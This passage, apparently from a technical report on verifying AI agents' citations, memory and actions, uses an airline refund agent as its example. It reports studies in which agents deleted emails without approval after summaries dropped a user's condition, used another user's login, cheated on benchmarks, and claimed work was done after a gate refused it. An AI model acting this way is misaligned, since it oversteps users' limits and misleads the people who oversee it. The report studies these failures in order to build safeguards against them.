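The revision also worked better as a separate step. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call the lookup tool themselves while searching, they introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 0.8% across all three models when code did the lookup first. About 11% of the models' own lookups found no record. If a record exists and its title matches, the harness can copy it into the reference list without involving the model.

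### How often reference checkers are wrong

Current tools find most bad references but also flag many good ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free tools on 104 references they had verified by hand, 71 of them sound and 33 with problems. The table's last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Bad references found (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Recall | Precision |
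|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

At best, about half of the flags were correct on a test set where nearly a third of the references were bad. The false alarms came from errors in extracting references from PDF files, incomplete details, and real works missing from the databases. The last cause is the hardest to remove, because a government report or thesis may not be in any scholarly registry, so a lookup can't distinguish it from a made-up work.

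A model that checks citations can look more accurate on clean test data than on real manuscripts. In *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in a test set built from tidy database records. It wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references collected from actual manuscripts, and its precision fell from 100% to 21%. The researchers' own system, which searches the web and scholarly databases before a model decides, found 95% of the bad references in the manuscripts with 75% precision.

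HALLMARK has a similar limitation. Every real reference in its main test sets appears in at least two databases, so the benchmark doesn't test how tools handle unlisted works. GPT-5.1 still wrongly flagged 41% of these real references when it worked from memory and 48% when it could search databases. With search, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. The best results came from running a rule-based tool first and passing only the undecided references to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this combination caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. Kim and colleagues present these results as an upper limit on performance, because they developed the rule-based tool alongside the benchmark. They also found that the ranking of tools changes with the definition of a bad reference, such as whether a real paper with the wrong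 venue counts.

The value of a flag depends on how common invented references are. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1%. They then removed references to non-academic sources, extracted the unmatched titles again, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real works still had no match, so they used the unmatched rate from before LLMs came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

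By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN (a repository for social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. The total is fairly credible because it accounts for the baseline, but this method can't show which references are false.

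An audit of biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* (2026) and summarised by Badalova and Mayr, found far fewer invented references, 4,046 in about 2.5 million papers. It verified only references that had an identifier, so it would have missed any invented reference without one. It also found a steep rise in affected papers, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

At arXiv's rate, 10,000 references would include about 39 invented ones. A checker as good as the best combination in HALLMARK would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 370 real references. Fewer than one in ten flags would be correct. An agent's unedited draft probably contains a higher share of bad references. If 10% of the draft's references were bad, about three in four flags would be correct.

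People therefore need to review the flags. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS passed references flagged by software to human reviewers in 2026. Ali and Elawady also advise examiners to review flagged references. In their small pilot, Claude Sonnet 5 found all ten invented references among 100 and Gemini Flash 3.5 found nine, but they don't report how many sound references the models flagged. When a registry has no record of a work, an agent pipeline can return *unresolved* and have the agent supply a page or file that proves the work exists.

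### Matching a quotation

Quote matching tests whether

normalised quotation occurs in normalised text of the cited passage

Without normalisation, the check would reject many correct quotations, especially from PDF files, where a line break may split a word and a single character may stand for "fi". A workable procedure is:

1. Take the text of the cited passage only. A sentence that appears in some other document is a wrong citation.
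2. In both texts, convert curly quotation marks to straight ones, long dashes to hyphens, joined letters to separate ones, and accented letters to one standard encoding.
3. Remove invisible hyphens and rejoin words split at the end of a line. The pieces "non-" and "refundable" could form "nonrefundable" or "non-refundable", so accept both.
4. Remove formatting marks and footnote numbers, then replace every run of spaces and line breaks with one space.
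5. Convert both texts to lower case.
6. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and require the parts to appear in the same order within one clause or paragraph.
7. Search for the result, and save its position in the original text so that a reviewer can see the whole sentence.

Normalisation should preserve numbers and small words. Removing all punctuation would turn €4.20 into €420. Approximate matching is riskier still. Deleting "not" and a space from "Passengers may not cancel within 24 hours of departure" leaves 50 of its 54 characters unchanged, so a rule that accepts 90% similarity would pass a quotation with the opposite meaning. The check should also require a minimum quotation length, because the word "refund" occurs on almost every page of a fare policy.

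When a quotation doesn't match the source, the harness can return the missing words to the agent. Hirsch and colleagues do this in their evaluation. A model must copy the sentences that support a claim, and code searches for each one in the source. If any are not found, the model gets a list of the missing sentences and up to five more attempts. In a live pipeline, it would be safer to allow fewer attempts and then remove the claim than to let the agent delete the quotation marks and keep the sentence.

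The rule can't check paraphrases. If the agent writes that insured passengers can cancel when they are ill, without quoting anything, the code has no exact words to search for. The harness can require a supporting quotation for every factual claim, even if the customer never sees the quotation. A judge then only has to compare the claim with a short passage.

### A correct quotation from the wrong fare

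Suppose the customer with booking R7, a Basic ticket, had asked earlier about upgrading, so the search returned the conditions for the Basic and Flex economy fares. The agent writes, "You can get a full refund. Clause 12 of our fare conditions states: 'The passenger may cancel before departure and receive a full refund.'" Clause 12 is real, but it is in the chapter on Flex tickets.

| Check | Result for the citation of clause 12 |
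|---|---|
| Supplied passage | Pass: the search returned clause 12 |
| Address | Pass: the document opens |
| Title and version | Pass: these are the current fare conditions |
| Quotation | Pass: the words match exactly |
| Support, judged on the quoted sentence alone | Probably pass: the sentence promises a full refund |
| Fare class of the clause = fare class of the booking | Reject: Flex is not Basic |

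The comparison in the last row needs no interpretation, because the booking record contains the fare class and the airline can attach the same field to every passage when it adds a document to the collection. A clause that covers several fares gets a list of fare classes, and if a clause has no fare class, the check returns *unresolved*. The scope filter at retrieval could not have removed clause 12, because a question about upgrading needs both sets of conditions. The check requires the agent to return each claim with the booking it concerns, so that code can compare it with the right record.

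Any judge that runs afterwards should receive the chapter heading and the whole clause along with the quoted sentence, because the sentence after it might begin with "This does not apply to".

### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues measured how often a citation passes the simple checks but doesn't support its claim. They had 14 models write research reports using a search agent. For each citation, code tested whether the link worked, and an LLM then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts. The table shows some of the results.

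| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the 11 leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims. Checking only for broken links would reveal no problems with GPT-5.4's citations.

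The exact level of support is less certain than the gap. The judge counted unclear cases as failures, and the parser matched uncited sentences to the next citation, which may not have been meant to cover them. Both choices lower the scores. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked. One plausible reason is that a model with many pages in its input mixes up which fact came from which page. If so, limiting the number of sources per section might help more than another search.

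Code can do a small part of the support check by requiring every number in a claim to appear in the cited passage. Hirsch and colleagues describe a sentence about the accounting firm PwC that cited a press release for a $1 billion investment and added that this was about 0.5% of the firm's annual fee income. The press release did not contain the percentage, so a search for "0.5" would have caught the unsupported figure. As with quote matching, the check must handle different formats, since "$1 billion" and "$1,000 million" are equal. It should return *unresolved* instead of *reject* when a number is missing, because the agent may have calculated it correctly from figures on the page.

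### Citations lost between agents

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Each agent rewrites the text it receives, so a citation can disappear or end up on the wrong sentence at any handoff.

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors in three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared the output of each agent with that agent's own input, using four types of error:

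- Hallucination: the input does not fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but the part that does so had no citation.
- Uncited output: the input had a citation, and the agent dropped it.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some citations and left out one that the sentence needs.

A pipeline can drop a citation when one agent reuses another's finding. In AI-Q, a researcher agent cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the statement that the company planned to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator repeated the statement in the report but left out the citation.

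An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, made these comparisons. Its labels matched human annotators' labels for 76% of 50 test sentences, so the results below are approximate. Each figure is the share of sampled sentences or snippets with an error, across 20 research questions.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summary of one page | None made | 0.9% | 14.9% |
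| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | None made | None made |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft by a separate reporter | None made | 61.6% | None made |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Steps that combined several pages made many more errors than steps that handled a single page. The model matters too. TrajectoryKit ran a small open model at every step, while AI-Q's orchestrator used GPT-5.2 and MS-Agent's used GPT-5. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached a precise, invented statistic to a real source. The number check above is well suited to catching these invented statistics.

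Hirsch and colleagues traced each unsupported sentence in the final reports back to the agent that had introduced the error. In AI-Q, they attributed 84.7% of errors to the orchestrator, and most of these were missing or incomplete citations. That share probably overstates the orchestrator's role, because the tracing starts with the last agent and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing counts only the orchestrator's error.

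Some errors passed through the orchestrator unchanged. In one run, a search service's summary included a claim, found in none of the retrieved pages, that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with other agencies. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the URLs that came with the summary, and the orchestrator copied both into the report. The links worked and the pages were about the right office. A check that compared the report only with the researcher's notes would have passed the sentence, so the support check has to compare the report with the original page.

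Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. AI-Q's researchers already appended raw snippets from the cited pages to their notes. One version removed the rewritten notes and passed only the snippets to the orchestrator. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their sentence.

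| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The five-point gain in recall is promising but uncertain, since each recall figure has a standard error of about four points. Passing snippets also lets code check them against the source at every handoff, which it can't do with rewritten notes, because each snippet is an exact copy from one identified page.

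When agents do need to rewrite text, the harness can make them return each statement with a list of source identifiers, and compare the lists before and after the handoff. Code can reject a statement that has lost all its sources or gained one that no input contained. It can't check whether a statement that merges two notes still needs both sources, so the harness sends those statements to a judge with the original snippets.

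## Checking what is carried over in memory

The note "customer has travel insurance" in the airline agent's memory doesn't reveal who provided the information, which trip it concerned or whether it still holds. Agents carry information forward in three main forms:

- A summary replaces the earlier part of a long conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so near the limit the harness has a model summarize the conversation and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.
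- Notes hold facts, preferences and lessons from one session for use in later ones.
- Shared records, such as plans and requirements, pass information among several agents.

In all three, a later step works from a shorter or older version of something that an earlier step read in full.

### Summaries that drop conditions

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction and a prompt such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30. The compaction summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept it.

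Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. An agent can ignore even an instruction it has just received, so the delete tool also needs a gate that enforces the instruction.

The team then placed 15 such conditions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word). Models, most of them small, summarized the conversations, and the summaries kept 17% of the conditions on average. Shorter conversations helped a lot, with summaries keeping about 90% of conditions at 10,000 tokens in one set of agent runs. Marking a condition as important helped less, raising the share kept from 9% to 22% for one summarizer.

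Larger models lose conditions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. Although the prompt for each summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Across models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.9 after the first summary to 1.9 after the tenth, because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a lost rule.

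A team that watches only task scores would probably miss this. For the two models with the largest input limits, scores were nearly the same whether compaction happened early or late. The cheating observed in the study began before the first compaction, so the study doesn't show that lost rules caused cheating.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can work out what it is building from the files it has written, while an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" exists only in the conversation.

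The remedy is for the harness to keep conditions in a separate list, outside the summary, and add that list word for word after every compaction. Code then confirms that each entry is in the model's new input. The operator's rules are easy to list because their text is known, but finding conditions in a user's messages takes a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any condition to such a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the conditions. On test questions with two options, the share of answers that respected the condition rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading the user's side of a 100,000-token conversation took at most 13 seconds. The code can't detect the 5% to 10% of conditions that the model left off the list.

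### Notes that are wrong, old or someone else's

Suppose the customer wrote, "I think my credit card includes travel insurance." Memory software may shorten this to "customer has travel insurance". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) documents this kind of change. Software that extracts facts from conversations turned a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement, and an agent in charge of access rights granted access because of it. The agent responded to the confident wording, and naming a source in the text made no difference. The source should therefore be stored in a separate field that code can test.

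Repeated rewriting makes notes worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept condensing their past runs into notes improved briefly or leveled off, then declined, in some cases performing worse than the same agents without memory. GPT-5.4 lost accuracy on 19 puzzles that it could solve every time without notes. If the original records are kept unchanged, the harness can go back to them when a rewritten note looks doubtful.

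A note that was correct when saved can also stay in memory after the fact it records has been revoked. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five widely used memory systems and found that none reliably withheld revoked facts. Some never recorded the revocation, some recorded it where the application couldn't read it, and some showed it but returned the fact anyway. Two systems returned both the revoked record and its replacement, and in every scenario they ranked the revoked one higher. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. A guard that withheld revoked facts worked wherever it could read the revocation label or the returned facts had incompatible values.

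Finally, a note in memory may be about a different user. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared memory with 763 logins from many users. Searches returned another user's login for 85% of the apps a task required, but the agents rarely used it. But in a stress test where the memory lacked the user's own login and presented a stranger's as the user's, seven agents used that login in 80% to 94% of runs.

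Naming the owner in each entry reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs. But when the memory contained no wrong logins, the labels reduced each model's successful tasks by three to five. A filter on the owner's account number, like the one for customer records in document search, would keep the stranger's login out of the model's input.

### Where a note came from, whether it is in force and whether it was ever true

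These three questions are easy to confuse because a single word, "verified", could answer any of them.

| Question | For the insurance note | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | A customer's message, or the insurer's record | A source identifier saved with the note |
| Is it still in force? | The customer may have cancelled the policy | The current version of the source and its dates |
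| Was it ever true? | The customer may have misread the card's terms | Evidence from outside the memory |

If the harness keeps the records, rules can check whether a note has a genuine source and whether anyone has withdrawn it, but not whether it is true. If the customer was mistaken, the note can pass both checks and still be false. Comparing it with the insurer's database helps only if the database is right.

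A rule can at best limit what each kind of source may justify. The airline could let a customer's remark prompt a question about insurance, but require the insurer's record for a refund. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls what a stored item may justify its "authority". It recommends recording authority for every item, along with the item's scope and source, whether it can change, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a commitment to act. Recording sources also makes it easier to find and remove notes that someone planted deliberately, a problem that *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies.

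### Checks when the agent saves a note

When the agent saves a note, the harness can require structured fields and test each one.

| Field | Example | Test before saving |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | R7 insured: yes | The value has the declared format |
| Source | Insurance record 118, version 1 | The trace shows that the agent read this version |
| Type | Fact from a record | A customer's message can support only the type "customer's claim" |
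| Scope | This customer, booking R7 | The customer matches the login, and the booking matches the source |
| Valid until | The day the policy ends | The date is no later than the one in the source |
| Conflicts | None | No current note on the same subject and scope has a different value |

The note "customer is always insured" would fail because its scope covers every booking and no record supports that.

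A new note that conflicts with an old one may still be correct. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible responses to a conflict as add, update, merge, supersede, quarantine and reject. If both notes come from insurance record 118 and the new one cites a later version, code can mark the old note as superseded. If a customer's message contradicts the insurer's record, the result is *unresolved*, and the harness can quarantine the new note until someone settles the conflict.

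This comparison works only if the notes have the same subject field, so code won't detect that the free-text note "card covers cancellations" conflicts with "R7 insured: no".

The type of a note also affects how it should be stored. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a programmer's preference, "always target Java 11", stored in the same search index as a week of tool logs. The logs can crowd the preference out of the search results even though it is still in memory. Keeping preferences in a separate collection avoids this.

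### Checks when the agent recalls a note

At recall, the harness decides which notes can enter the model's input. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine four tests for an agent that returns to a team after others have changed the shared work:

usable = authorized AND in force AND applicable to the task AND linked to a source

For the insurance note, the customer's login must match, the policy must not have ended or been replaced, the note must concern R7, and its source must exist. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that checking that the source exists doesn't show that it is true.

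Code can check whether a note is still in force when someone has recorded a replacement, a revocation or an end date, but often nobody has. If the customer changes the destination from Rome to New York and the insurance covers only Europe, the note becomes useless even though nobody has withdrawn it. TRACE handles such cases with a model that looks for later events that might affect a note, then examines each note and event together.

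In experiments, TRACE did no better than ordinary memory systems when updates stated what they replaced. But on a test of unstated consequences, it raised a Qwen model's accuracy to 52%, from 30% with the best of five simpler methods. On a subset of that test, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per case, 2.3 times as many as the simpler methods. A system that updated related notes whenever new information arrived was more accurate (81% against 59% for TRACE) but used four times as many tokens as TRACE.

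The simplest policies are to restore every old note, which keeps stale ones, or to start with an empty memory, which discards valid ones. In another test, TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected over 98% of the invalid information. But for two of the three models, starting with an empty memory gave slightly more accurate answers overall. Saving valid notes has a clear benefit only if the agent can't easily get the same information again.

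### Which notes to re-check when checks are limited

A source link is useful only if someone follows it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested which links agents follow when they can't follow them all. Each agent inherited six short notes about a business with declining figures and could look up the source records of two. According to one note, a targeted discount had led to customer losses and the company must not repeat it. A newer record had withdrawn this ban, and any agent that looked up the note would see that record. Each agent then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, which gave it a reason to repeat the discount.

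Six Claude and GPT models looked up the note in 20% of cases when it contained a ban, compared with 67% when it didn't. The agents seem to have treated a firm rule as settled. When the ban was out of date, they still followed it in 116 of 150 cases (77%). All 32 agents that saw the newer record made the decision it supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't see it.

Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two lookups with the critical one. Decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, and ten models from other developers showed a similar gain. This measures how much harm choosing better lookups could avoid, but in a real system no one would know in advance which note is stale.

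Other changes were closer to something a developer could use:

- With four lookups instead of two, agents checked the critical note in 89% of cases, compared with 17% with two.
- Displaying the date of the latest source record beside each note brought no measurable improvement.
- One sentence telling agents to prefer notes that state a limit on a possible action raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 of 150.

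The last result probably overstates how well the sentence would work elsewhere. Only three of the six notes contained a limit, so picking two of those three at random would have included the stale one two-thirds of the time. The stale limit also applied to the most tempting action.

The experiment is a strong reason to take this choice away from the agent where possible. The archive marked superseded records, so code could have found the stale ban with six lookups and no judgment. A checking budget matters when a lookup is slow or costs money, or when a model has to read the result. In those cases, the harness should first re-check the notes that forbid or permit the agent's next action.

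### The read-set rule

A note can pass at recall and go out of date before the agent acts. The last check therefore comes just before the action. The read set is the list of records that the agent's plan relied on, with the version of each when read. The rule is:

allow the action only if, for every record in the read set, current version = version when read

Suppose the customer had insurance for R7 when the agent saved its note, and cancelled the policy last week.

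| Record | Version when read | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Fare policy | 12 | 12 |
| Booking R7 | 3 | 3 |
| Note about the insurance | 1 | 1 |
| Insurance record behind the note | 1 | 2 |

The gate stops the cancellation because the insurance record has changed. Without the last row, it would let the cancellation through, because nobody has edited the note itself. The read set therefore has to include a note's sources as well as the note.

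The rule would fail if the policy reached its end date, because the record can stay at version 1 after the insurance has lapsed. The gate therefore also has to check the policy's dates, as the version filter does for documents.

Software can collect the read set without help from the model. *S-Bus* (2026) reconstructs it from logged requests for data and rejects a change if any record the agent read now has a newer version. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that edit the same files. When it rejects a change, it returns the file's current content, the differences since the agent's last read, and a list of other files that have changed. The agent also gets a short reservation on the file so two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

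### Plans that another agent made

A log of the current session can't show what an earlier session or another agent read. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a shipment from version 3 of a customer's requirements. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent retrieves the latest requirements and the latest plan, which is still based on version 3, and ships the cancelled order.

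The PlanFence tool saves each plan with the identifiers of the records it was based on. Before an important action, it compares three versions of each record: the one the plan used, the one the acting agent holds, and the one the record's owner currently has. It allows the action only if all three match. If they don't, it fetches the current record and lets the agent replan once, then blocks the action if the new plan also fails the check. It also blocks the action if information is missing, so the design is fail-closed.

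A test of the saved links ran the S-Bus checker on 30 plans whose requirements had changed before another agent took over. The checker detected none of the changes when it had only the second agent's log, but detected all 30 when it also had the versions each plan was based on. PlanFence detected 29, and the remaining trial failed while the software was starting.

In 30 live runs with five agents, PlanFence led to a correct result every time. A system that only refreshed the agent's memory failed every time, but this comparison is harsh on it because the refresh came after the agent had chosen its action. When the refresh came first, the agent chose correctly in 28 of 30 runs. All 30 tasks still failed, because a second agent, which reviewed the result, still had the old requirements and undid the correct action.

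The check took about 0.14 to 0.24 seconds per action over a simulated mobile network, plus about 0.6 seconds for a model call when the agent had to replan. Sending every update to every agent was faster when updates were rare, at 0.05 seconds per action, but took 1.2 seconds when they were frequent.

PlanFence also blocked work and missed some problems. When relevant records changed twice a second and the agent took two seconds to replan, it blocked all 30 actions. In one live run, a record changed between the check and the action. The surest way to prevent this is to check the versions and make the change in a single database transaction, which isn't possible when the action is an email. PlanFence also can't detect changes to a record that the developer didn't declare as relevant. In a test where no records changed, two of 30 plans were wrong even though every version matched.

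### Changes that do not matter

A new version doesn't always make a plan wrong, so the read-set rule causes false blocks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares several conditions that a gate can test just before an action. Three of them would give these results for R7, where the agent is about to cancel an insured booking:

| Change since the agent read its data | Has anything in the database changed? | Has a record in the read set changed? | Is R7 still insured today? |
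|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer moves a flight | Reject, a false block | Pass | Pass |
| This customer updates a phone number in the insurance record | Reject, a false block | Reject, a false block | Pass |
| This customer cancels the insurance | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The last condition looks best here, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. If the insurer added an exclusion for illness to the same record, R7 would still be insured and the gate would pass the cancellation, whereas the read-set rule would stop it. One reasonable way to combine the two is to reread the record and replan when its version has changed, and to block only if the new plan fails too.

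Checks that wrongly block an agent can waste a lot of work when agents share records. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent edited a text while another reviewed it. Two standard database methods for preventing conflicts discarded the reviewer's result in every session, after the model had done the review. One of them also missed errors because it checked only agents that wrote something. In three runs, an agent read the first version of a support ticket and passed on its conclusion without saving anything, so the method ran no check when the ticket changed.

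### Repairing notes or reading the source again

When a source changes, the harness can repair the notes made from it, or the agent can skip notes and read the current source each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared these options on hospital records, using two older 7-billion-parameter models. The models had to list a patient's medications after someone withdrew or replaced a document.

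Removing the withdrawn document and everything derived from it worked well, and no method listed a withdrawn drug in 288 attempts. Replacements were harder for models using notes. When a prescription changed to a new strength, both models listed the new strength for only 8 or 9 of 13 patients if they used repaired or rebuilt notes, compared with all 13 if they read the current documents. In each failure, the notes contained the new strength but the model left it out of its answer. Models that re-read the documents sometimes omitted other medications. Counting only lists with the new strength and every other medication, re-reading succeeded for 9 or 10 of the 13 patients and repaired notes for 7 or 8, a difference too small to be conclusive.

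Chu's system also had a read-set gate, which never blocked anything during the runs because they were sequential and no record changed between reading and saving. As a control, Chu left the old notes in place after a replacement. Both models then listed the outdated strength for 8 of 13 patients. The gate let these lists through because its read set held the versions present at the start of each task, when the notes were already out of date. In scripted tests, the gate stopped an action after a relevant change and ignored an unrelated one. The system needed another check to remove outdated notes before the task began.

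Repairing only the affected notes took a fifth to a tenth of the tokens needed to rebuild them all. But creating, repairing and using notes still took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens in total as re-reading the records, because the records were short and the notes were longer than the originals. With records of about 10,000 tokens, notes took fewer tokens overall than re-reading after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the model had cut its extraction short and left information out. Re-reading only the documents relevant to the task took the fewest tokens at every record length.

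The airline's insurance record is short and can be retrieved with one lookup, so there is little reason to store its contents in the agent's memory. The agent's note could hold just the record's identifier, and the harness could fetch the current version whenever someone asks for a refund. Memory is more useful for information with no other source, such as a customer's request never to be called before noon.

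## Checking an action before it takes effect

Until the agent calls a tool that changes something, its errors exist only as text. The airline can replace an outdated policy passage or delete a wrong note without any customer noticing. Once the cancellation tool runs on R7, the €420 leaves the airline's account and another passenger may buy the seat. A superseded policy, a misread clause and a stale note can all lead to this call, so a check just before it can stop errors that every earlier check missed.

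Most tool calls don't need a gate. Im notes that each tool in τ²-Bench is labeled by whether it only reads data or also writes it. Gating the tools that write data covers most of the risk, but some reads need a gate too. For example, an airline can't take back a booking record once its agent has shown it to a stranger.

### Tools that enforce the policy and tools that don't

Reddy and colleagues call a tool policy-permissive if it runs any well-formed call, even one that the company's policy forbids. For example, an airline cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. A self-enforcing tool also checks that the call follows the policy. A retail cancellation tool of this kind may check that the order is still pending and the reason is valid, and return an error if either check fails.

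When a tool is permissive, the policy exists only in the model's instructions, so a forbidden call goes through as a silent failure. A self-enforcing tool rejects the call with an error and changes nothing, so a gate would only repeat the tool's own test. To find out which kind a tool is, a developer can send it one forbidden call per rule in a test environment and check whether the data changed.

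### The gate step by step

1. The harness intercepts the proposed call before the tool receives it.
2. The gate reads the current data from the system that owns it, such as the booking database.
3. It tests the rule.
4. It allows the call, or returns a reason in place of the tool's result.
5. The agent reads the reason and makes a new plan.

Interception has to cover every route to the outside world. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intercepts calls in the agent's own software and in two common libraries for web requests. Code that opens a network connection directly still bypasses it.

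The rule for cancellations could look like this. It follows the benchmark's airline policy, which also allows business passengers to cancel and prohibits cancelling a trip that has already begun.

```
check_cancellation(booking_id, customer, reason, now):
    b = read booking(booking_id)
    if b is unavailable:             UNRESOLVED "no booking record"
    if b.customer != customer:       REJECT "not this customer's booking"
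    if any flight in b has departed: REJECT "trip has already begun"
    if b.cabin == business:          PASS
    if now - b.booked_at <= 24 h:    PASS
    if airline cancelled a flight:   PASS

    p = read insurance(booking_id)
    if p is unavailable:             UNRESOLVED "no answer from insurance"
    if p is none or not valid today: REJECT "no valid insurance"
    if reason is unknown:            UNRESOLVED "ask for the reason"
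    if reason in {illness, weather}: PASS
    otherwise:                       REJECT "reason not covered"
```

The check takes the customer's number from the login, the time from the harness's clock, and the reason from a judge or a person. The order of the tests matters, because if the test for business class came before the test for departed flights, a business passenger could get a refund for a trip already flown.

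R7 is an economy ticket booked three weeks ago, so the check continues to the insurance record. If the policy has lapsed, the check rejects the call. If the policy is valid, the check returns *unresolved*, and the agent must ask for the reason before the cancellation can proceed.

A gate needs accurate data to catch wrong actions reliably. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested agents on projects where some steps were blocked, cancelled or already done, and a gate refused those steps. When the researchers introduced errors into the gate's record of the project, success fell from 98% to 72% with about one error per run and to 41% with about two.

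When a check refuses an action, the agent has to learn why immediately. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, and a small model's replies said the work was done after 70 of 86 refusals. When the notice came in the same turn, this happened after none of 89 refusals. The reason should name the fact that failed the check and suggest a permitted next step, such as "No valid insurance for R7. Tell the customer that this ticket can't be refunded, or offer a person."

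### Four gates on an airline benchmark

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues reported testing such gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-Bench. GPT-4o mini attempted every task five times without gates and five times with them, while GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. The four gates blocked ineligible cancellations, baggage changes that broke the allowance rules, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to any record the agent had not read in that session.

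Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 21. In a replication that ran each task 15 more times on new random seeds, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds, though the replication used the same 50 tasks.

An airline also needs to know whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time. The measure for this is pass_k, the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is

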